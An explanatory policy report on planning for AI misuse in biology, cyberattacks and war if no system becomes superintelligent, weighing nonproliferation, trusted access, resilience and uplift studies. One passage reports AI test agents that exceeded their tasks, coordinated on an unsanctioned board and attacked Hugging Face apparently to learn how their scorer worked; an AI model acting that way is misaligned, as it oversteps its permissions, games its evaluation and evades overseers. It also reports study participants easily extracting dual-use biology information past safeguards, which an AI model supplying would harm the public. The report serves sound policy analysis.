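# Managing the risk of AI misuse in biology, cyber and war if no system becomes superintelligent

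## What does planning for AI misuse without superintelligence involve?

AI misuse is harm that a person or organisation deliberately causes with the help of artificial intelligence. The consequences could be gravest in biological weapons, cyberattacks and war. Planning for these cases means deciding who may use the most capable AI systems, how closely to monitor that use, and how well to prepare the people and machines that an attack would hit. Much of the public argument about AI risk is about a different possibility, that a superintelligent system will outthink humanity and escape its control. A government that sets this possibility aside must still deal with people who use powerful AI to cause harm, and the policies that suit that problem may differ from those that suit an uncontrolled superintelligence.

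### The assumption

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning and strategy. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its benchmark is a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition excludes systems that excel in only one field, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

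Planners assume that no AI system becomes superintelligent. AI may beat experts at particular tasks and run long jobs without supervision, but no system outperforms humanity in general or determines events by itself. The outcome of an attack or a war still depends on what people and organisations do.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) defend a stronger view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as "normal technology", like electricity and the internet, meaning that it may transform society but remains a tool that people can control. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. Critics reject this position, for instance in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the economy over decades rather than years. A planner can doubt all of this and still ask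 which policies make sense if no system becomes superintelligent. The essay offers little guidance on war because it leaves out military AI, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis of its own.

Even without superintelligence, AI is very capable. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. As an example closer to misuse, Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI project in which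 AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, all of a type that lets someone with limited rights on a machine gain greater control of it.

By the definitions above, the Riemann proof does not mark the beginning of superintelligence, because a proof is an achievement in one field and a mathematician worked alongside the model. Some observers wonder whether it does, as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) notes. But the assumption that no system will become superintelligent looks less safe at the end of 2026 than a year earlier, and a run of comparable results in fields such as strategy or laboratory science would cast serious doubt on it.

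Existing AI abilities also get cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, through better hardware and more efficient programs. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They caution that the trend may slow, and that in contests such as cyber-defence both sides may need the newest and most expensive models. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a criminal group, and later one person, will be able to afford work that only a rich state can afford now, even if the best models never improve again.

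### Misuse, accidents and autonomous action

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as the loss of jobs. Malicious use, also called misuse, differs from the others because someone intends the harm. If patients suffer because a hospital relied on a faulty program, that is an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of the cases once hospitals used it. In autonomous action, an AI system takes a harmful course that neither its user nor its developer asked for.

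A break-in in July 2026 shows how closely autonomous action by AI can resemble misuse. OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws, and it intended them to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI did not know that the attack was under way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Although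 a criminal might have wanted the same break-in, this one was not misuse because no user ordered it.

The distinction matters because some defences, such as identity checks, bans and the threat of prison, work only against people with bad intentions. Stronger computer security also helps when no such person is involved. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that measures against misuse, such as hardening critical infrastructure, would also protect against AI systems that act against their makers' wishes.

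### Attackers and the chain from intent to harm

Discussions of misuse often cover four kinds of actor. A lone person has few resources and nobody to consult, but also no accomplice who might reveal the plan. A criminal group usually wants money and will repeat whatever makes it. An armed group, such as an insurgency or a terrorist organisation, has political aims and may have funds, territory and weapons. A state can also have laboratories and intelligence services, and can work on a project for years.

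These labels are rough. The lone person may be a trained virologist, and the armed group may have no one who can program. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The list responds to Zhang's complaint that developers often test a model for dangerous abilities without stating which attacker they have in mind. A finding that a model "helps with" a harmful task means little unless we know whether it helps a beginner, who lacks everything, or a state programme, which may have lacked only speed.

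Planning also has to cover governments, which may sponsor attacks that other countries must stop, and may use AI in their own armed forces. Limits on that military use depend on what each government will accept. A company's rules for its customers do little to restrain a government that builds its own system.

Any attacker must form the intent to cause harm, acquire the knowledge, obtain the materials and carry out the plan. The damage then depends on how the victims and the authorities respond. A biological attack requires physical materials and work in a laboratory and then in the outside world, while a cyberattack requires mostly computers and software and is carried out on a network. Because AI deals in information, one would expect it to help with more of these steps in cyberattacks than in biology, though only evidence can show how much it helps in each.

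An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the chances multiply. Suppose a plan has five steps and an attacker has an even chance at each, independently of the others. The plan then succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI makes one step certain to succeed, that rises to about 6%. If AI instead raises the chance at every step from 50% to 80%, it rises to about 33%. Real steps are rarely independent, and an attacker may get to retry some of them, but the arithmetic shows why moderate help with every step can matter much more than impressive help with one. For the same reason, defenders can keep the whole plan unlikely to succeed by keeping one step very hard, even if the others become much easier.

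Many of the steps in an attack look innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI for phishing, which means tricking people by email into giving up their passwords. The attacker reads public profiles and writes persuasive messages, as marketing departments do every day. A model that receives only the request for a persuasive email cannot tell whether it comes from an attacker or a marketer. Such abilities are called dual use because they serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The same virology, for example, can help to make a vaccine or a weapon. A rule that blocks every dual-use request therefore also blocks doctors, researchers and the engineers who repair software.

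### Expected harm

A simple formula ties these pieces together:

**expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per successful attack**

In a hypothetical example, criminals attempt a certain fraud 200 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and take $2 million per success, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected harm quadruples to $80 million a year, even though criminals still take $2 million per success.

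Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a slightly finer version, which splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. AI can raise every term by enabling people who previously lacked the skill, letting each attacker strike more often, reducing mistakes, and opening up larger and better-defended targets, where a success does more damage. In their models of nine types of cyberattack, no single term accounted for most of the added risk, though they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

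Planning for AI misuse involves measuring uplift, which is how much better someone does a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available, such as the internet. A model that only repeats what any textbook contains provides no uplift, even if its output looks alarming. Uplift is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate how well the same attacker would have done without the AI, and that baseline changes as search engines and older models improve.

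Expected harm is an imperfect guide to policy because very different dangers can have the same expected harm. A thousand thefts of $1 million each cost $1 billion, which is also the expected cost of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Companies and police can learn from each year's thefts, but the catastrophe may leave no trace until it happens. A society might also reasonably pay more than the expected cost to avoid the catastrophe. Much cybercrime resembles the thefts, while a biological attack that starts an epidemic resembles the catastrophe.

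### Where defences act

Each family of defence works on a particular part of the chain, and through it on one or more terms of the formula.

| Defence | Part of the chain | Term it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to the most capable models | Knowledge | Attempts and chance of success |
| Monitoring what users do with a model | Knowledge and execution | Attempts and chance of success |
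| Delaying the spread of a capability | Knowledge | Attempts, while the delay lasts |
| Checking orders for made-to-order DNA | Materials | Chance of success |
| Repairing software flaws | Execution | Chance of success |
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biological countermeasures | Harm | Damage |
| Law and punishment | Intent | Attempts |

The table simplifies how the measures affect each other. For example, delay does little unless someone uses the time to repair software or stockpile vaccines. The law also requires companies to adopt the other measures.

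How a developer releases a model determines which of these defences are available. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates expected harm by multiplying the volume of attacks, the chance of success and the harm for each route to an attack, then weighting each route by how far the release exposes it. The same model can therefore have a different expected harm under different release terms.

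With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Customers use the model through the developer's own service or a partner's. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests and can add classifiers, separate programs that flag or block requests or answers that look dangerous. Zhang points out that the developer can also update these filters after release, watch for suspicious patterns of use, withdraw a customer's access or shut the system down.

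The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions safety research and the decentralisation of power as benefits, and a hospital or a small country may value a system that no foreign company can switch off. But the paper describes outside filters on such models as trivial to disable, and puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. The developer also cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

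Researchers are trying to build protection into model weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses training methods that resist tampering and methods that make a model "unlearn" dangerous material, and describes reliable techniques for open-weight models as less well studied than those for closed models. Until such methods hold up against a determined attacker, once a model with a dangerous capability is published, protection will depend mostly on defences outside the model: controls on materials, patched software, medical preparation and the law.

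## Which policies gain or lose support if superintelligence never arrives?

Some of the best-known proposals for governing AI come from people who expect superintelligence, and others from people who worry mainly about terrorists and criminals. These proposals rest on different premises, though public debate often treats them as stricter or looser versions of one policy. A government that plans only for misuse has reason to drop some, narrow others and spend more on the rest.

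### Stopping, centralising or sabotaging AI development

The case for halting AI development depends most directly on superintelligence. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Yascha Mounk in an interview that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, everybody on the planet will most likely die. If so, almost any economic cost of stopping would be worth paying. Without superintelligence, the main remaining argument is that a pause would give defenders time. But a pause on new models would not stop criminals from using existing ones, or keep those from getting cheaper to run. It would also hold back the AI tools that defenders use to find software flaws and develop medicines. If the next model seemed likely to bring a specific new danger, that would be a reason to withhold that model until defences were ready, a much narrower measure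 than halting all development.

Central control of AI becomes harder to justify. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses a national programme to build superintelligence, on the premise that a race with China has already begun. It warns that superintelligence would concentrate power in ways that traditional checks and balances cannot handle. Someone who expects a single system to settle the balance of world power may accept that danger so that a government is in charge of it. Without such a system, the country would accept the same danger for a much smaller benefit. Central control would also make it easier for a government to misuse AI against its own citizens. The state still has reason to control its own military systems and to make companies guard the weights of dangerous models, but neither requires a national monopoly.

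Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed sabotage as a deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under their proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each great power would expect its rivals to disable any of its AI projects that seemed about to give it dominance. The rivals would start with covert sabotage and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but warns that it could escalate into war. A project with enough AI agents repairing its software might also become so hard to sabotage that only missiles could stop it.

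A state might run these risks to prevent a rival's permanent dominance, but it would hardly do so over a model that is somewhat better at programming or chemistry. Its rivals know this, so they would not believe the threat. Terrorists would have little to fear anyway, because they have no large data centre to lose. States can still deter cyberattacks by threatening to retaliate, but this does not restrict the technology itself.

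### Chips, open models and trusted access

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would license exports to China of some advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's H200. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent…* (2026) defends the decision. It argues that a blockade could make sense if delaying China by a few years let American firms reach superintelligence first, because the United States might then gain a permanent advantage. Without the prospect of superintelligence, it argues, strict controls mostly shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and help Chinese chips replace theirs. It builds on an article by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who tied chip policy to whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or reaches a plateau.

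AI could also keep improving quickly without becoming superintelligent, a possibility this choice leaves out. AI's mathematical results later in 2026 contradicted the commentary's February judgment that progress had stalled. If AI is strong but limited, chips still affect how many hacking agents a rival's intelligence service can run and how quickly its army can analyse sensor data. Export controls then resemble older controls on military technology. They are worth having if they slow the rival enough to justify the lost trade, but a near-total blockade is difficult to defend.

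Chip export controls can succeed against a rival state's largest computing clusters and still fail completely against a terrorist. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two targets for policy. One is the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time. Training these takes enormous clusters, and export controls can plausibly limit who builds one. The other is a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the power grid. Once someone has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls rapidly, and Toner considers export controls useless for preventing anyone from stacking eight processors in a basement. She told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there has been very little agreement on what the chip controls are for. Without that agreement, people will also disagree about whether the controls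 work.

The case for permanently banning open-weight models is also weaker without superintelligence. A published superintelligence might be impossible to control or recall, while the worry with less capable models is that attackers will remove their safeguards. That is still a good reason to withhold particular abilities for a time. But open models also help small organisations defend themselves and keep a few companies from controlling the technology. A ban in one country would also have limited reach because, as Brookings notes, Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish capable models of their own.

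The case for trusted access holds even if superintelligence never arrives. Trusted access means giving a model's more dangerous abilities only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that could break into computer systems on its own, and decided not to release it to the public. In *The Most Powerful and Dangerous AI Model Yet*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes how the company instead shared it with a small group of firms so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems. Thompson acknowledges that a sceptic might see the decision as marketing, but the arrangement makes sense as long as the model is good at hacking and Anthropic can tell defenders from attackers.

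Resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks, gains the most support. Patched software and vaccine stockpiles might achieve little against a system that could out-plan humanity, but they work against human attackers, who make mistakes and run out of money. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued early for more attention to such measures. They observed that controlling the development and spread of AI systems becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls hinder beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

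### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including chip controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open weights. These policies concentrate control in governments and the companies that develop models, while resilience policies usually spread it among the people and organisations that use AI or have to defend against it. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending against phishing with email filters, browsers that block malicious websites and security training for staff.

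Their main practical objection is that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. That barrier no longer protects anyone if a model's weights leak, its safeguards fail, or an adversary trains an equivalent model. They compare the danger to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If many applications depended on the same few AI models, one flaw could likewise expose them all. In a 2026 reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they added that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could break the barrier too. The damage would be worse in a society that had trusted the barrier and prepared no other defenses.

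This is a good argument against relying on nonproliferation alone, but a weaker one against combining it with other defences, because a country can restrict a model and repair its hospitals' software in the same year. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that restriction draws attention away from other defences, which may be true of some governments but not others.

They also object that licensing would concentrate power. It would reduce competition, and only researchers inside a few companies would have the deep access to models that safety research needs. If AI remains a tool, the dangers come from the people who use it, such as terrorists, governments that undermine democracy and, most commonly, businesses that exploit others. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations may strengthen some of these people. Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should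 not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle counts more against restrictions justified by fear of superintelligence than against those justified by fear of misuse, because hardly anyone denies that terrorists and computer criminals exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly, since organisations have to redesign their work before they benefit. In their reply to Thompson they concede that this slowness gives no protection from misuse, because an attacker does not have to go through organisational adoption. Many defenders do, including hospitals, which must find the money for new security tools, test them and train their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. Their theory therefore implies a dangerous period in which attackers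 already use a new ability and most defenders do not. They accept that the change may be rough, recalling that 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites in the early days of the internet. Society survived those attacks and learned from them, but a first attack with an engineered virus might do much more harm before society could learn from it.

Resilience also requires more of government than restrictions on AI companies do, because it takes laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is bad at this. They see this as one reason politicians are tempted by restrictions, which a president can impose alone.

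### Unforeseen abilities and extraordinary powers

Thompson agrees with much of this. In his May 2026 essay, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he notes that US economic growth is average, unemployment is under 5%, and employment and wages have risen for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable to AI. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers. According to their reply, he argues that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because its risks emerge in ways that even its developers do not foresee, and that it could quickly become dangerous in many new fields besides hacking and biology. In his words, this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

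Thompson's essay also discusses superintelligence, but the argument from surprise works without it. If a developer learns only after training that a model can do something dangerous that lawmakers did not foresee, a law that lists forbidden abilities will not cover it. A new law may take a year, and someone must be able to hold the model back in the meantime. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos, but a competitor with less money or fewer scruples might have released it. Resilience is only a partial answer. Backups and protective masks help against attacks that nobody predicted, but a vaccine or a software patch usually has to wait until someone has identified the threat.

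Narayanan and Kapoor reply by describing what makes an intervention extraordinary. They give three marks:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of anticipated harm that nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product someone else might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

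The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary testing before a model's release low on this scale and call chip export controls modest. They mainly fear escalation, because a government that seriously tried to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to restrict open-weight models and even online access to capable closed ones, and would face the same demand again with the next powerful technology.

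The three marks are not enough to judge a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor support stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These checks act before any attack and burden suppliers and honest scientists, so they have two of the three marks. They are still sensible because the burden is small and the danger specific. A law against releasing certain AI models, passed after public hearings, would have the same two marks. To choose between the two policies, we need to compare how much of a burden each imposes and how much harm it prevents, which the marks do not measure.

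Thompson's argument also has weaknesses. Developers do foresee some dangers. Toner cites a report in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and such a warning gives ordinary lawmaking a chance to work. When officials cannot predict what models will be able to do, they also cannot tell which ones to stop, which makes special powers hard to target. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Thompson is vague about the restrictions he has in mind. Governments can also abuse special powers. When contract negotiations between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down in 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation typically reserved for Chinese firms suspected of spying. Thompson found this jarring, as he wrote in his introduction to the podcast episode *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not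 Survive This Technology*.

A narrow power would fit his argument better than a broad one. For example, an agency could hold back one model for a few months on published grounds that a court can review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues similarly in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects some binding government action to be necessary but wants it to be as narrowly targeted as possible, because rules often backfire and can coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right.

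### Keeping AI from terrorists

If superintelligence never arrives, the case for nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* holds up much better than its case for deterrence, because nonproliferation concerns terrorists. As Toner explains the reasoning behind such proposals, AI is getting better at programming and scientific research, which could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. Some groups would try, society cannot reliably stop them, and a single success might kill thousands or millions of people. Toner accepts this reasoning, none of which mentions superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that governments should track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models and require technical safeguards. Even hostile governments share an interest in these measures, just as they do in keeping nuclear material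 from terrorists.

Their proposal also withstands one of the objections to it, Narayanan and Kapoor's point that adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. A terrorist cell cannot train such a model itself and depends on what others publish, sell or fail to guard. If every capable developer holds back a dangerous ability, the cell does not get it. But one developer could give the cell access by publishing it, and the number of capable developers keeps growing.

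Toner rejects only the conclusion that indefinite restriction is the sole way to manage the danger. A task that once took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later, so a lasting ban would need increasingly intrusive enforcement and become less effective. She would use the delay from restrictions to prepare defences. She acknowledges that this might fail if several threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. She also reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, turn out to want dangerous releases delayed by a year or two, which is close to her own position. The two sides can therefore spend a lot of effort arguing about permanent restrictions even when they agree on a temporary delay.

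### Does a pandemic-scale worst case justify precaution?

An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, but whether a restriction on AI is worth having also depends on how much it lowers the chance of one and how much it costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage and that a restriction costs $10 billion a year in lost research and business. The restriction breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point. Lowering the chance by a full percentage point would be worth $100 billion a year, while lowering it by a thousandth of a point would be worth $100 million, a hundredth of what the restriction costs.

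Nobody knows which of these figures is nearest the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI risk offers neither. Forecasts therefore often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer measures that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This favours vaccines and disease monitoring, which also help in natural epidemics, over restrictions on AI, which do not and could do harm if they slowed medical research.

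But because of the same ignorance, nobody can show that the danger is small. Nobody can recall a virus or a published model, so waiting for proof of harm, as regulators do with many ordinary products, would be reckless. The worst case justifies acting on good evidence that a model provides dangerous help, and accepting heavy burdens for measures that work, but not adopting measures that barely change the odds. As the only argument, it would justify nearly anything, and Toner notes that some members of the AI safety coalition have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to technological risk.

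Narayanan and Kapoor go too far the other way when they write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, on the grounds that existing defences will also work against attackers who use AI. If a defence stops 99 of every 100 attempts and AI raises the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000, ten get through instead of one. The defence is as effective as before, but it would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to keep people as safe as they were.

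### Encryption, bomb-making instructions and uranium

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the history of encryption that governments should not restrict a new technology by default. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software, proposed to require a secret way for the government to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case shows that software is hard to contain and that a restriction can threaten benefits its supporters have not imagined. It is weaker evidence about dangerous technologies, because encryption mainly protects people, and while it can hide a criminal's messages, it does not teach the criminal to break into a power station.

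Bomb-making instructions are a closer match, because they do help attackers. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions online. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime, and society has lived with the remaining risk. But an AI model might answer a reader's questions and work out why an attempt failed, which a page of instructions cannot do. A disease also spreads, while a bomb does its damage in one place. The precedent therefore supports tolerating AI help that adds little to a textbook and could do only limited damage. It gives little guidance on a model that takes a beginner step by step through making a pathogen.

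Supporters of restriction prefer to compare AI with nuclear weapons, which most countries still do not have. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that limiting their spread took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and worked only because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI resembles this imaginary case more than the real one, though access to large clusters of advanced chips still limits who can train the newest models. In biology, the nuclear comparison fits the materials better than the AI model, because an attacker still needs a pathogen and laboratory equipment, which governments can control much as they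 control uranium.

Historical examples do not always support restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that dynamite terrorism helped bring about expanded FBI surveillance, a growth in state power that society accepted. But they also cite automated bug-finding tools, which stayed freely available and ended up helping defenders.

### What both camps support and where they differ

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. Both camps want developers of the most capable models to disclose their safety measures, and want independent auditors to test models during training, not only at the end. They support protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and technical expertise inside government.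 They would not let current AI systems control nuclear weapons or other critical systems on their own, and they see value in defenders adopting AI. These measures remain sensible even if the group's forecasts are wrong. The group predicted, for example, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 have already contradicted that.

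Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend systems for early warning and for reporting harmful incidents, which they expect to help whatever AI becomes. They are more cautious about promoting open models and competition, which would help if AI stays a tool but could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government that is unsure whether superintelligence will arrive should also hesitate to promote them, because it cannot take back a published model if superintelligence does arrive.

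The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, says that its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over whether AI will soon improve itself in a rapid loop. Assuming that superintelligence never arrives largely removes this dispute. The factual questions that still divide people over misuse are narrower:

- How much uplift does AI give an attacker? If it adds little, restrictions on models cost more than they are worth.
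- How soon does a dangerous ability become available to everyone? A delay of several years would make restriction valuable in itself, while a delay of a few months is useful only to people who are ready to act in that time.
- Will hospitals, utilities and small agencies adopt better defences before attackers exploit the new tools? Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on this more than on any claim about AI itself.
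- Can developers detect a dangerous ability before they release a model? The more often they fail, the stronger Thompson's case for a power to stop releases.
- Can governments carry out long, dull programmes of repair and preparation, and can they be trusted to give up emergency powers once they have them? The answers may differ from country to country, and so may the best policy.

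## How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Beginners do far better at written and computer-based biology tasks with AI. The largest public laboratory trial found little benefit, but it tested models from mid-2025. There is much less evidence on the stronger models of late 2026, or on how much AI helps people with scientific training.

### Knowledge, skill and materials

Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, hands-on skill and materials. A person needs knowledge to find a procedure and work out why an experiment has failed. Hands-on skill comes from practice. A trained biologist, for example, can keep cells alive for weeks without contaminating them and can see when they are unhealthy. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. The materials include chemicals, equipment and either a pathogen or the DNA to build one. Someone who has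 made a pathogen must still turn it into a weapon that works outside the laboratory.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. It also argues that materials are a lower barrier than for nuclear weapons, because much of the work needs only common laboratory equipment. A chatbot can supply knowledge directly, but it can teach skill only by describing what to do and commenting on photographs. It cannot supply materials, though it can help a buyer decide what to order. A beginner may therefore still be unable to do the work, even with help from a model that answers questions like an expert.

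### Tests on paper and on computers

The strongest evidence of uplift comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written questions, using AI for some and only the internet for others. The other 47 could program, and most worked on one long computing task, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The AI users could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

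Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a plausible range of about 2.6 to 6.9. Expert scores were available for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat experts without it on three of them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite the safeguards.

Only ten people answered the written tests, and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. A ratio also doesn't show the starting point. A rise from 5% to 21% correct is fourfold but still leaves most answers wrong. The study may also understate what AI can do, because the models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them.

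Anyone can now download a model with this kind of knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 open-weight models on a SecureBio test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48% and 61%. According to SecureBio, a score of 31% beats the median expert, even when experts answer questions chosen to match their specialty.

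AI agents can also do some of the computer work involved in an experiment. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks, including designing DNA fragments and writing code for a liquid-handling robot. Every agent outperformed the median expert on all three. In a real laboratory, a robot running code from one OpenAI model assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Robots could weaken the skill barrier by doing some of the manual work that requires training, though somebody still has to obtain, load and maintain them.

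### Trials in the laboratory

In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin by inserting a gene. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the ChatGPT group had four successes in total. The paper reports a total of three for the internet-only group, but describes only one additional success, which would make two.

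In groups of five, one person's luck can change a group's result by 20 percentage points. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, and the researchers concluded that the task was too easy to show a clear difference between the groups. The pilot is more useful for showing how people use AI. In an early version, a chatbot that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

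*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. It took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

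Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. Together, these tasks model building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The trial found no sign that AI helped people complete all three core tasks, which was its main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four (P = 0.759).

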